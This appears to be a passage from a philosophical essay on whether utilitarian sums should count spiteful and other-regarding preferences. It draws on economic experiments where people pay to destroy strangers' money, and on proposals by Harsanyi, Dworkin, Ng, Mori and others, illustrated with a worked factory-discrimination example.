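Both defences depend on how common and how strong hostile preferences are. Economists have studied this since about 2000 by letting people destroy a stranger's money for no financial gain.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, recruited 116 people, mostly students, at Warwick University. In groups of four, they won or lost money by betting. Two of the four also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. After this stage, the richer pair had about £11 each and the poorer pair about £6 each. Each person could then anonymously pay to destroy the others' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed.

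Of the participants, 62.5 per cent destroyed some money, and the average person lost almost half of what they had. The price did not affect how many people did this. The amount they destroyed fell clearly only at 25p, where people still spent about 15 per cent of their own earnings on destroying money.

If a pound is worth the same to everybody, a person who pays 25p to destroy a pound has an *a* of at least 0.25, so five such people would outweigh their victim's loss. This is far above the 0.001 in the arena example. The experimenters topped up anyone whose balance fell below zero, which could have made destruction free for people who expected to lose everything, but they found no sign that this affected the results.

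Most of this destruction had motives other than spite. Poorer players destroyed about a pound more for each pound their victim had received as an undeserved gift, which suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. Richer players seemed to expect this and retaliate in advance. Only about 15 per cent of the richer players who destroyed money took at least as much from the poorer players as from the other rich one, and none of the poorer ones did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear that many people will pay to harm those who already have less. It also supports Hare, who listed the envy, hatred and malice that inequality produces among his utilitarian reasons for favouring equality.

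### Separating spite from envy and fear

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove envy and unfairness as motives for harming others. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each member of a pair could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings at no cost. They had the same expected earnings, so neither had a general reason to feel cheated. In one version of the game, victims could see what their partners had done, while in the other a random loss made it hard to tell.

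Students destroyed a partner's money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner could see that they had done it, and in 39.4 per cent when the loss could have been due to chance. Those who happened to have earned less did not destroy more. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people take pleasure in being nasty, but they admit that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

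Later experiments show how much this fear matters. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews games in which only one player can destroy anything, so the other poses no threat.

| Game | Destruction when both players can strike | Destruction when only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game in which a strike disables the other player (2014) | 77.8% | 0% |
| One-round version (2013) | About 50% | 4% |
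| "Destructor game" (2012) | – | 15.5% |
| Online game with American adults (2026) | – | 11% |

Most people who destroy money in two-sided games would apparently leave a harmless stranger alone. The remaining share, between none and about one in six, is a better estimate of how many people are spiteful in these settings. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), by Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, reports an experiment that points to a similar figure. Players played only once and had to pay to destroy money. According to Jeon and Mago, the damage was five times what the player paid, and 25.8 per cent destroyed money when the loss could be mistaken for chance. Of these, 56.3 per cent expected the other player to do the same to them. So about 11 per cent of all players paid to destroy money without expecting the same in return.

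In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed money in 29 per cent of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20 per cent of the maximum possible. These averages include destruction motivated by envy, revenge and fear, and the rate ranges from 14 per cent of decisions in games about cooperation to 60 per cent in feuds. The online supplement, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gives 19 per cent when people had earned the money and 38 per cent when the experimenters had handed it out. In the games most like Abbink and Sadrieh's and Zizzo and Oswald's, charging for destruction made people destroy money less often but did not reduce the average share they destroyed.

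### Crowds, minorities and poor places

Hare's sadist acts alone, but Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, found that people behave worse when a group hides who made the decision. Among 795 Slovak university students, 4 per cent paid to destroy a stranger's money when they decided alone. The share was 13 per cent when each student belonged to a group of three and nobody would learn whose decision had counted. It fell to 7 per cent when group members could see one another's choices, and to 2 per cent when they had to discuss the decision and agree.

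The 4 per cent may therefore be too low for a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences. Some of the others seem to have wanted to do harm but held back because they would have felt responsible. A government that persecutes people on its citizens' behalf relieves the citizens of this responsibility, so their scruples would no longer offset their satisfaction. The low figure after discussion helps Hare's case more, because real policies usually have to survive some public argument.

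In another experiment, described by Jeon and Mago, adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy their peers' destructive behaviour when the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost vanished. This supports Hare's claim that permitting cruelty causes further harm, and his hope that hostile desires can change. It also suggests that a minority's safety can depend heavily on how a few people around them behave.

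Substitutes seem to work too, at least against mild hostility. Destruction fell significantly when experimenters gave participants something else to do, which suggests that some participants had been bored. It fell almost to zero when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property.

Poverty may make people more willing to harm others. In a study of livestock herders in southern Namibia, 40 per cent of those from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23 per cent of those from better areas. Among herders who did not expect to be victims themselves, the figures were 22 and 7 per cent. The areas were culturally similar, but the researchers could not assign people to them at random, so something other than scarcity might explain the gap. If scarcity does increase spite, people who produce nothing in a poor society are at risk for two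 reasons, because the utilitarian sum protects them least when consumption is low, and that is also when the most people are likely to want them harmed.

### From small change to serious harm

All these experiments involve small sums, and nobody in them feels pain or loses a home. One study in Jeon and Mago's review found that participants destroyed slightly less when the money was real rather than hypothetical, but even the real stakes are only a few pounds.

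Jeon and Mago's model separates two ways a person could enjoy destruction. One is a fixed pleasure in the act itself, however much damage it does, and the other is a pleasure that grows with the damage. Someone who pays 20p to destroy a pound might feel either. The table shows how many such people it would take for their combined pleasure to equal a larger loss, if destroying the first pound gives each of them pleasure worth exactly 20p and a pound is worth the same to everyone.

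| Victim's loss | If the pleasure grows with the loss | If the pleasure is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 5 | 5 |
| £100 | 5 | 500 |
| £100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |

If the pleasure grows with the loss, a few spiteful people in almost any village are enough to create a problem for Hare. If the pleasure is fixed, the problem arises only when an entire nation turns on one person. Abbink and Sadrieh's figures fit the second possibility somewhat better. When students could destroy money and have the loss blamed on chance, they destroyed about half of the maximum on average, although destroying all of it would have cost them nothing. But they may have held back because a very large loss would have revealed that chance wasn't responsible.

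The experiments could also exaggerate spite. Karakostas and colleagues note that when participants can do nothing except destroy money, some may do it just to have something to do. Bauer and colleagues found that people chose destruction less often when they could also choose to be kind, and advise caution about the high rates in the standard game. But the victims in most of these games are anonymous strangers whom participants have no reason to hate. The one in ten who will harm such a stranger for a few pence are a poor guide to what a committed Nazi would have given up to be rid of his neighbours.

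## Proposals to leave hostile preferences out of the sum

Neither Hare's arguments nor the experiments show that hostile preferences will always be outweighed. Some utilitarians would therefore remove them before adding up the rest, a step the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering preferences" in 1986. But people who want to be rid of a minority often have several reasons, and it is not obvious which of those reasons to exclude.

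Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The town's other 10,000 inhabitants belong to the majority. A proposed law would give the 100 jobs to members of the majority, and the minority workers would lose 50 units of welfare each, or 5,000 in total. The majority would gain in four ways.

| What members of the majority want | Who wants it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
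| The jobs | 100 people, 40 units each | 4,000 |
| Not to work beside the minority | 900 people, 1.5 units each | 1,350 |
| The pleasure of seeing the minority excluded | 10,000 people, 0.1 units each | 1,000 |
| A law that matches their moral view that the minority should not have such jobs | 10,000 people, 0.05 units each | 500 |

The gain in the last row involves no feeling. These people would want the law to pass even if they never learned that it had, so they gain only if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. If every preference counts, the majority gains 6,850 units and the law raises total welfare by 1,850.

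### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum. He argues that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person, however strong, cannot oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and all his preferences still count except the hostile ones.

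This removes the 1,000 units of pleasure. Harsanyi also leaves out the 500 units, because he defines social utility by people's personal preferences, not their moral views. The 4,000 units from the jobs stay. The 1,350 units are harder to classify, since a man who dislikes having minority colleagues might be malicious or might just be particular about whom he works with. The law lowers the total by 1,000 if his dislike is antisocial and raises it by 350 if it is not.

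Harsanyi has no general rule for such cases. In a footnote he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need respect only people's legitimate interests, but notes that Nelson never gave a clear criterion of legitimacy. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarianism, but leaves it for another occasion.

The exclusion also conflicts with Harsanyi's equal-chance argument. Someone with the same chance of being each of the 10,100 inhabitants, with that person's tastes, would choose the law because it raises average welfare. The legal theorist Eric Rakowski made a similar complaint in 1991 about utilitarians who ignore what people want for others. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang replies that utilitarians can start instead from an ideal observer with equal concern for everyone, who might well refuse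 to consider malice. This is a reasonable starting point, but a utilitarian who adopts it can no longer use the equal-chance argument to justify the sum.

Harsanyi also believed that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained how someone could believe this and still exclude malice. The exclusion implies only that the rest of us have no obligation to satisfy a malicious wish, even if satisfying it would benefit the person who has it. But then some welfare does not count towards how good the outcome is, so this defence gives up welfarism, as Chang accepts.

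### Dworkin's external preferences

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains, Dworkin calls a preference personal if it is about what the person who holds it does or gets, and external if it is about what other people do or get. He would count only personal preferences. In one of his examples, a white applicant favours a law school that excludes black students. His preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances of a place, and external if he has contempt for black people.

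Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. It makes a person's chance of getting something depend on how much other people respect or like him, as well as on how many of them want the same thing. A minority worker in the factory would compete with the person who wants his job and also with thousands of people who want nothing for themselves.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered in 1979 that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because a man who cares mainly about what happens to other people would have less influence on the sum than his selfish neighbour. Hart is right about the arithmetic, since each preference enters the sum once, whatever it is about. Chang adds that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. Dworkin later said that he meant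 "double counting" as a summary of his argument rather than as the argument itself.

Critics have also doubted whether anyone can draw Dworkin's distinction clearly, according to the Penguin Dictionary. Chang points out that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". If satisfaction at the minority's exclusion is a good that the majority can enjoy, their preference for that exclusion is personal. The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely devoted an article to the distinction in the *Duke Law Journal* (volume 1983, number 5).

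In 1985 Dworkin gave a different argument, about a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so Dworkin thought they would contradict themselves by being neutral about a preference based on denying this. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions this contradiction. If the Nazi got his way, it would be because his side had the larger total, which is not the justification he believes in. Similarly, a returning officer can count votes for a party that wants to abolish elections without agreeing with it.

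Even if this argument worked, it would exclude the wrong preferences. It would remove the 500 units, which come from a moral view, but not the 1,000 units, because someone can enjoy seeing the minority excluded without believing any theory about it. It would also remove the preferences of people who accept Rawls's theory of justice, since it too contradicts utilitarianism. Dworkin's objection to letting a person's job depend on his popularity is more convincing than either argument. A utilitarian can adopt that objection as a moral principle, but it does not follow from counting everyone equally.

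### Counting happiness only

Ng also accuses preference utilitarians of double counting. The charge makes more sense in his theory because he thinks only happiness ultimately matters. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) imagines a man who wants only his own happiness and a woman who wants her own but also gives his half as much weight as hers.

| Option | First person's happiness | Second person's happiness | Total happiness | Total satisfied preference |
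|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| *y* | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Adding up satisfied preferences favours *y*, but only because the first person's happiness counts one and a half times. Ng thinks *x* is clearly better.

Ng distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. Someone may feel happy or unhappy about how others fare, or may want others to do well whatever the effect on their own happiness. Economists had told Ng that the second kind does not exist, so he offered a test. The Devil makes you choose between perfect bliss for yourself with hell for everyone else, and very slightly less bliss for yourself with a pleasant life for everyone else. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt cannot reduce your bliss. Most people would choose the second option, though it makes them less happy.

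Ng would count the feelings and ignore the detached concern. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) gives a personal reason. He cares about strangers somewhat less than he cares about himself, and if the sum already counts their happiness in full, he would not want his partial concern for them added on top. A spiteful person could accept this reason less easily, because the sum counts in full the happiness he wants to reduce. But Ng's rule ignores both detached kindness, which would raise the weight of another person's happiness above 1, and detached spite, which would lower it below 1, so everyone's happiness keeps a weight of 1.

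This rule would protect the hated prisoner in a distant jail from people who never hear what happens to him, but it would not protect the victim in the arena, because the spectators' pleasure is real happiness. In the factory case, Ng's rule removes only the 500 units that come from the moral view, so the law still raises the total by 1,350.

Ng defends counting feelings about other people by imagining two women who draw lots to decide which of them must die. One has no close friends, while the other has many relatives who would suffer greatly if she died. Ng thinks most people would hope that the woman with relatives survives, and he objects that Dworkin's rule would exclude a mother's grief for her child. This is a good objection to Dworkin, but Ng's principle also counts the discomfort Williams's prejudiced citizens feel when they see members of a minority in the street. Ng accepts that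 governments may have to disregard many such feelings in practice because counting them has bad side effects. His protection for the minority therefore depends on the facts, as Hare's does.

### Selfish preferences that depend on prejudice

The worker's wish not to work beside the minority is the hardest to classify. It is about his own surroundings, so it seems personal, but he would not have it without his prejudice. Dworkin calls such preferences "parasitic upon external preferences" and excludes them.

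Chang objects that this excludes far too much. Someone may live simply so that others can have more, and an environmentalist may enjoy recycling because of her political beliefs. If their satisfaction does not count, a government that could easily stop them would have a reason to do so. Kaplow and Shavell argue that, under Dworkin's rule, an opera singer should not perform if she would not do it for the fee alone but does it because she likes pleasing the audience.

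Chang would therefore exclude external preferences but count personal ones that grow out of moral or political beliefs. On this view, people's wish not to come across pornography in public is a legitimate reason to restrict its display, even if they have moral reasons for that wish, but a wish to stop others from looking at it in private does not count. By this test, the factory worker's wish seems to count, since he is describing the working day he wants for himself. Chang says only that we need not exclude all preferences of this kind, so he could still exclude the worker's, but he would have to explain how it differs from the environmentalist's.

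The table shows that the law's fate depends on the answer.

| Rule | Gains that count | Effect of the law on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | 6,850 | +1,850 |
| Count only happiness | 6,350 | +1,350 |
| Exclude external preferences but keep personal ones that depend on them | 5,350 | +350 |
| Exclude external preferences and personal ones that depend on them | 4,000 | −1,000 |

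The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested in 1978 that preferences should not count when they deny that people have equal worth. His proposal would count the environmentalist's satisfaction and exclude the worker's wish if it comes from contempt. But the worker might say that the minority are as good as anyone and that he simply prefers his own kind. Another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, notes that people who think it immoral for women to perform certain roles need not think that women and men differ in moral worth. A rule that excludes only preferences based on judgments of inferiority would still count the preferences in both cases.

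People can also suffer from prejudice that they do not share. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a white mother had lost custody of her daughter after marrying a black man, because a Florida court feared that other people's prejudice would make the child suffer. The United States Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that private biases may be beyond the law's reach but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". The child's suffering would not have come from any hostility of her own, so no filter based on a person's own motives would exclude it. A utilitarian can still defend the ruling by arguing that giving in to prejudice makes it last longer, or that losing her mother would hurt the child more than other people's prejudice would.

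None of these rules helps the minority if the majority gains enough from the jobs alone. If each new worker gained 60 units instead of 40, the jobs would be worth 6,000 units to the majority and would outweigh the minority's loss of 5,000. The sum would then favour sacrificing the minority even after laundering had removed the hostile preferences.

### Kindness and resentment

At first Harsanyi excluded only hostile preferences and kept kind ones. But kindness can also put a minority at a disadvantage. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but even more pleased when other white people do. Suppose nobody in a majority of 1,100 or a minority of 100 is hostile, but each person gains 0.001 units of welfare for every unit that another member of their own group gains. Each unit of direct benefit then adds about 2.1 units to the sum if it goes to a majority member,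 but only about 1.1 if it goes to a minority member. Maximising the sum would therefore mean giving a medicine to a majority member who would directly gain 6 units rather than to a minority member who would gain 10.

Harsanyi later changed his mind, and by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones. This position is more consistent, but it also excludes the grief of the mother in Ng's example. Ng's distinction works better for kindness than for hostility. Ignoring parents' detached concern for their children loses little, since the children's welfare already counts and the parents' grief counts as a feeling. But most people want to exclude the feelings themselves when they are hostile. A rule that counted felt kindness and ignored felt malice would agree with most people's judgments, but avoiding double counting could not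 justify it.

Harsanyi excludes resentment along with sadism, though Rawls treats resentment as a moral feeling that people must be able to justify by pointing to a wrong. Suppose the law passes and the dismissed workers want their replacements to lose the jobs. Harsanyi's rule excludes this wish as well as the majority's spite. The workers' lost income and their wish to have the jobs back still count. But a utilitarian sum has no separate entry for injustice, so excluding resentment removes one of the few ways an injustice could affect the sum.

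A utilitarian could count resentment only when it is justified. This would include the dismissed workers' resentment but exclude the resentment of a man who thinks the minority stole "his" job. But deciding who has been wronged requires a theory of justice, which utilitarians wanted the sum to provide.

### Where the filter gets its authority

All the filters face some version of this objection, because each brings in a moral judgment before the adding begins. Goodin answers that the reasons for a filter can be "located in the logic of the social decision process". If we add up preferences because we care about everyone equally, we already have a reason to ignore a preference that some people should count for less. He also thinks that people's reasons for wanting something are still information about their welfare, so we can use them without abandoning an approach based on what people want.

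This answer shows that a filter need not be arbitrary, but utilitarians' different reasons for adding up welfare support different filters. Goodwill supports Harsanyi's original exclusion, and the view that only happiness has value supports Ng's rule. If the reason is what people would choose with an equal chance of being anyone, nothing should be excluded. A utilitarian who wants to protect the minority in the factory must therefore first defend a particular reason for adding, and cannot use the sum itself to do so.

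A filter can also override what everybody wants. If external preferences do not count, Ms B should read the disputed book, even though she and Mr A would both prefer that he read it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people be allowed to trade away rights of this kind. Chang's filter also avoids the problem, because it does not apply when everyone agrees. The ranking therefore changes suddenly when one person objects, which Chang defends by pointing out that losing even a penny to satisfy other people's external preferences is a sacrifice for them, while gaining a penny is not. The minority workers lose much more than a penny, so his filter applies to the factory.

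### Mixed motives in votes and machines

Even a justified filter would be hard to use, because when a member of the majority votes for the law, the vote does not show whether he wants a job or despises the minority. Dworkin thought this was a reason to have rights. A democracy cannot separate the personal and external preferences behind a vote, but it can forbid decisions that are likely to depend on external ones, such as bans on unpopular opinions or private sexual relationships. In his view, these rights protect people from majorities while keeping the idea that policy should normally satisfy as many personal preferences as possible.

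In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's exclusion to machines designed to learn what people prefer and help them get it. A machine that serves many people must weigh their preferences against one another, and Russell starts from Harsanyi's theorem. He represents a person's attitude to someone else by a number, which is positive if they care about the other person's wellbeing and negative if they want it to be lower. He suggests that designers could have machines ignore the negative numbers that represent sadism, but notes that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect and are much more common. Dworkin's problem with votes would also arise for a machine that learns from behaviour, because applying for a minority worker's job looks the same whatever the motive.

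### Deriving the exclusion from individual sovereignty

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reaches a similar exclusion without judging anyone's motives. The central axiom, individual sovereignty, requires that when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society rank them as that person does. A law that makes car passengers wear seat belts violates the axiom if a passenger would rather take the risk and nobody else is affected.

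The theorem needs two other assumptions. Individuals and society must obey expected utility theory, and each person's preferences about their own life must be separable from their preferences about other people's lives. Society's ranking then has to follow Ann's wishes for herself when only her life changes, Ben's when only his changes, and so on, whatever is happening to everyone else. Mori proves that society's utility must then be a weighted sum:

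*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ measures how well the first person's life goes according to their own preferences about it, and *a*₁ is a positive weight. What people want for others, whether kind or hostile, can affect only the weights.

This supports Dworkin's rule better than the charge of double counting does, because many people who have no view about external preferences will accept that individuals should decide what affects only themselves. But the theorem does not settle the factory case, because a man who minds having minority colleagues does not have separable preferences. How much he wants a job depends on who else works there. Mori notes the same difficulty with pupils who choose a school for its other pupils. The axiom also has nothing to apply to when the number of jobs is fixed and each must be filled, since no person's job can then change without changing someone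 else's. Mori extends the theorem to cases where some outcomes are impossible, and finds that the strength of the axiom then depends on which outcomes remain possible.

The theorem also leaves the weights open. Mori proposes to set them by how much people care about one another. Ann's weight is the geometric mean of the weights that all *n* people give her, which is the *n*th root of their product. With three or more people, this is the only rule that satisfies three further axioms. When a decision affects only some people, society must consider only how everyone regards those people. If everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. And it must not matter who holds which preferences.

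In an example of Mori's, three people give one another the following weights.

| | Weight for Ann | Weight for Ben | Weight for Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's view | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cara's view | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society's weights | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose a plan would take 17 units from Ann and give Ben and Cara 16 each. Ann supports it because she cares about the other two as much as about herself, and Ben and Cara narrowly support it too. But society's total is 8 + 8 − 17 = −1, so the rule rejects a plan that all three want. Mori accepts that the rule violates the Pareto principle. Avoiding this violation has its own drawback, because Eden and Piacquadio showed in 2026 that if social welfare rises whenever anyone's overall utility rises, what people want for others determines almost the whole ranking.

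The geometric rule assumes that everyone gives everyone else some positive weight, so it does not cover people who want others to suffer. It still applies when people care less about a minority, and Mori admits that society then inherits their prejudices. A person with many friends or a large family may also count for more than someone without them.

In the factory example, this could be enough to make the sum favour the law again. Suppose the only gain is the 4,000 units from the jobs, and nobody minds whom they work with or enjoys seeing anyone excluded. If each member of the majority gives the minority three-quarters of the weight they give one another, and the minority weighs everyone equally, society gives the minority a weight of about 0.75. The minority's loss of 5,000 units then counts as about 3,760, so the law raises the total by about 240. Mori suggests that if the geometric rule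 describes how existing political systems compare people's interests, it helps to justify courts and constitutions, which respond less directly to what the majority prefers.

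## Other ways of combining gains and losses

Removing hostile preferences does not protect the factory town's minority if the new workers gain enough from the jobs, so the problem may lie in adding gains and losses together. Two well-known examples suggest that it does, for different reasons.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes a case known as Transplant, in which a surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he says he sympathises but refuses. The surgeon could save five people by killing him, but everyone Thomson asked thought this would be wrong.

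The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the other example in 1998. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. But suppose that waiting would lower Jones's welfare by 50 units and the interruption would lower each viewer's by 0.0001. With more than 500,000 viewers, total welfare would then be higher if we left him there.

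### Using people and outweighing them

Thomson considers testing whether someone uses one person to save five by asking whether the rescue would have been possible if that person had vanished just beforehand. The surgeon in Transplant uses the young man, because he can't save his patients without the young man's organs. If Jones vanished, the viewers would still watch the match, so they don't use him. The objection on Jones's behalf is that a great many trivial pleasures can add up to more than his agony. That objection doesn't apply to Transplant, where each of the five patients stands to lose as much as the young man.

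Both complaints apply to the Roman arena, where the crowd needs a victim and each spectator gains very little. The sailors who ate Richard Parker used him, but their gains were not small. If a person who produces nothing vanished, everyone else would get the same extra consumption as they would from killing that person, so by Thomson's test they do not use the person. In a large society each of them also gains very little, so the person's complaint is the same as Jones's.

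### Separate persons

Critics often trace both complaints to the separateness of persons. Rawls argued that utilitarians take a principle that suits one person's life and extend it to a whole society. It makes sense to put up with the dentist today to avoid toothache next month, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. Rawls thought this reasoning no longer applies when the benefit goes to somebody else, and wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Nozick agreed that there is no social being that makes a sacrifice for its own later good, and that a person used for the benefit of others gets nothing in return.

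The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that Rawls and Nozick make their task of answering utilitarianism too easy. A utilitarian can start from the idea that a loss is worth bearing whenever it prevents a greater one, and treat prudence as the special case in which only one person is affected. This doesn't require believing in a social being or imagining that everyone is one person. To answer it, Rawls and Nozick need the further claim that gains can be balanced against losses only within a single life.

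Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, add that every beneficiary is also a separate person with only one life. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts that some people may bear costs for others without compensation. They also deny that utilitarians must treat people as interchangeable. Someone with enough antidote for only one of two poison victims should feel torn, not indifferent. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing that one.

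This reply is more convincing about Transplant than about the transmitter room. Each of the five patients can say, as the young man can, that this is the only life he has. No viewer has a complaint comparable to Jones's, because the viewers are separate people too, and a loss of 50 units exists only when their much smaller losses are added together. The separateness of persons is therefore a better reason to doubt that small gains add up than to doubt that five deaths are worse than one.

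### Extra weight for the worse off

One way to make it harder for many small gains to outweigh a large loss is to keep adding but give more weight to people who are badly off. Suppose a policy would reduce one person's welfare from 100 to 0 and raise that of *n* other people from 50 to 50.1. Utilitarians would favour this if *n* is more than 1,000. Prioritarians apply a function to each person's welfare that rises less steeply as welfare increases, then add up the results. If the function is the square root, the one person loses 10 and each of the others gains √50.1 − √50, or about 0.00707, so the policy is better if *n* is about 1,415 or more.

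| Rule | Beneficiaries needed if one person falls from 100 to 0 | Beneficiaries needed if one person falls from 50 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | more than 1,000 | more than 500 |
| Sum of square roots | about 1,415 | about 1,001 |
| Leximin | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Priority makes more difference in the right-hand column, where it doubles the number. In the other column, the first half of the person's fall takes away welfare that the others never had, and a prioritarian gives that loss less weight.

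A steeper function further raises the number of beneficiaries required. If one person falls from 100 to 1, more than 990 people must benefit to outweigh the loss in a simple sum, and about 2,305 if logarithms are added instead. With logarithms, no number of beneficiaries could justify a fall to exactly 0, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. But this protection depends on where zero is set on the scale, and it would also rule out letting one person fall to 0 to save a million others from falling to 1.

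Parfit thought that giving priority to the worse off could explain the transmitter room case, since Jones is much worse off than the viewers. He also argued that this view does better than refusing to add small benefits together. In one case, we can give either five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer or fifty more years to one adult. Someone who considers only the largest individual benefit has to choose the adult.

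However, as Chappell and Meissner accept, if Jones's suffering has any finite weight, enough viewers will outweigh it. They suggest that our reluctance to accept this is a mistake, because people respond in much the same way to a million and to a billion and can't really imagine either. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about enormous crowds, but it is less persuasive for 1,415 people, about the size of a large school.

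Giving priority to the worse off helps the disadvantaged people in the earlier cases. When Ann gets half as much welfare as Ben from any income, adding the square roots of their welfare gives her 3.9 of their 10 units of income, compared with 2 under the ordinary sum, though Ben still gets more. For a person who produces nothing, using square roots lowers the threshold standard of living, below which removing them improves the outcome, from 2.72 to 1.65 times *c*₀, the level at which life is just worth living.

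### When the worst-off person comes first

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, and the next worst-off matters only to break ties. It never favours reducing one person from 100 to 0 so that people at 50 can gain a little, because the lowest level of welfare would fall from 50 to 0.

Leximin's drawback is that it can impose large losses on others when the worst-off person has little to gain. Suppose that person has 10 units of welfare, and a policy would raise this to 10.1 while reducing a million other people from 50 to 11. Leximin favours the policy, even though the others lose 39 million units in total and the worst-off person gains only 0.1. Chappell and Meissner give the example of handing a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth instead of preventing a nuclear war that would start after that person's death.

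Leximin can also favour cruelty. Suppose a lonely sadist in constant pain has 10 units of welfare and would gain 0.1 by torturing a happy person, whose welfare would fall from 60 to 20. The lowest level would rise from 10 to 10.1, so leximin favours the torture, even though total welfare would fall by 39.9 units and the sum of the square roots of welfare would also fall sharply. Leximin abandons sum-ranking but not welfarism, so it treats the sadist's gain like any other, even though it comes from somebody else's pain.

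Rawls's own theory avoids this result because it compares people's income and opportunities, not their satisfaction, and protects basic liberties first. Sen and Williams note that economists commonly use a welfare-based version that has no such protection.

Leximin doesn't protect the young man in Transplant either. If all six people would otherwise have equally good lives, the worst-off person ends up with nothing whether or not the surgeon operates, so the choice depends on the second-worst-off person. That person lives if the surgeon operates and dies if he doesn't. Leximin therefore favours killing the young man, as the sum does.

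### Limited aggregation

Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person's life, but would save one life rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) tries to explain both judgments with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims.

*On Limited Aggregation* describes a view in which everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more help would raise the person's welfare, and the worse off the person would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and we add up only the relevant claims. Mann (2026) defends a view of this kind and gives the example that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death.

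Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and strength depends only on the amount at stake. Gains of 0.1 then never count against a loss of 100, so no number of mildly hostile spectators could justify the arena. In the factory town, each minority worker would lose 50 units, so only gains of 5 or more count. Only the gains from the jobs are that large, and they do not outweigh the minority's losses, so the law is not justified. Limited aggregation gives the same result as Dworkin's filter but does not depend on anyone's motives.

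But the cut-off also ignores small innocent gains, and it does not protect against large malicious ones. It also creates a sudden jump. If one person loses 50 units, a gain of 4.9 units for each of a million people counts for nothing, while a gain of 5 units for each of eleven people outweighs the loss.

Scanlon originally tried to avoid adding people's claims at all, but in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he calls this a mistake. If a rescuer can save either one stranger from a rock or several strangers from another, the single person's reason to want rescue counterbalances that of one person in the group. Nothing counterbalances the others' reasons, so the number of people matters when the harms are equal.

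Scanlon now thinks the transmitter room raises the question of which reasons are relevant, and that relevance doesn't depend only on the size of the gain or loss. The station should consider how many people are watching when it schedules routine maintenance, even though the same enjoyment has no weight against Jones's agony. He has no general account of relevance and accepts that it is broadly a moral question. Limited aggregation therefore has the same difficulty as the filters for hostile preferences, since both require a moral judgment before gains and losses are added.

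### Repeating the choice

Parfit also objected that a rule meant to protect individuals can leave every one of them worse off. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each, and we face this choice once for each member of a community of just over a million people. If we choose the year every time, everyone gains one year, but if we choose the minutes, everyone gains about a million minutes, or roughly two years.

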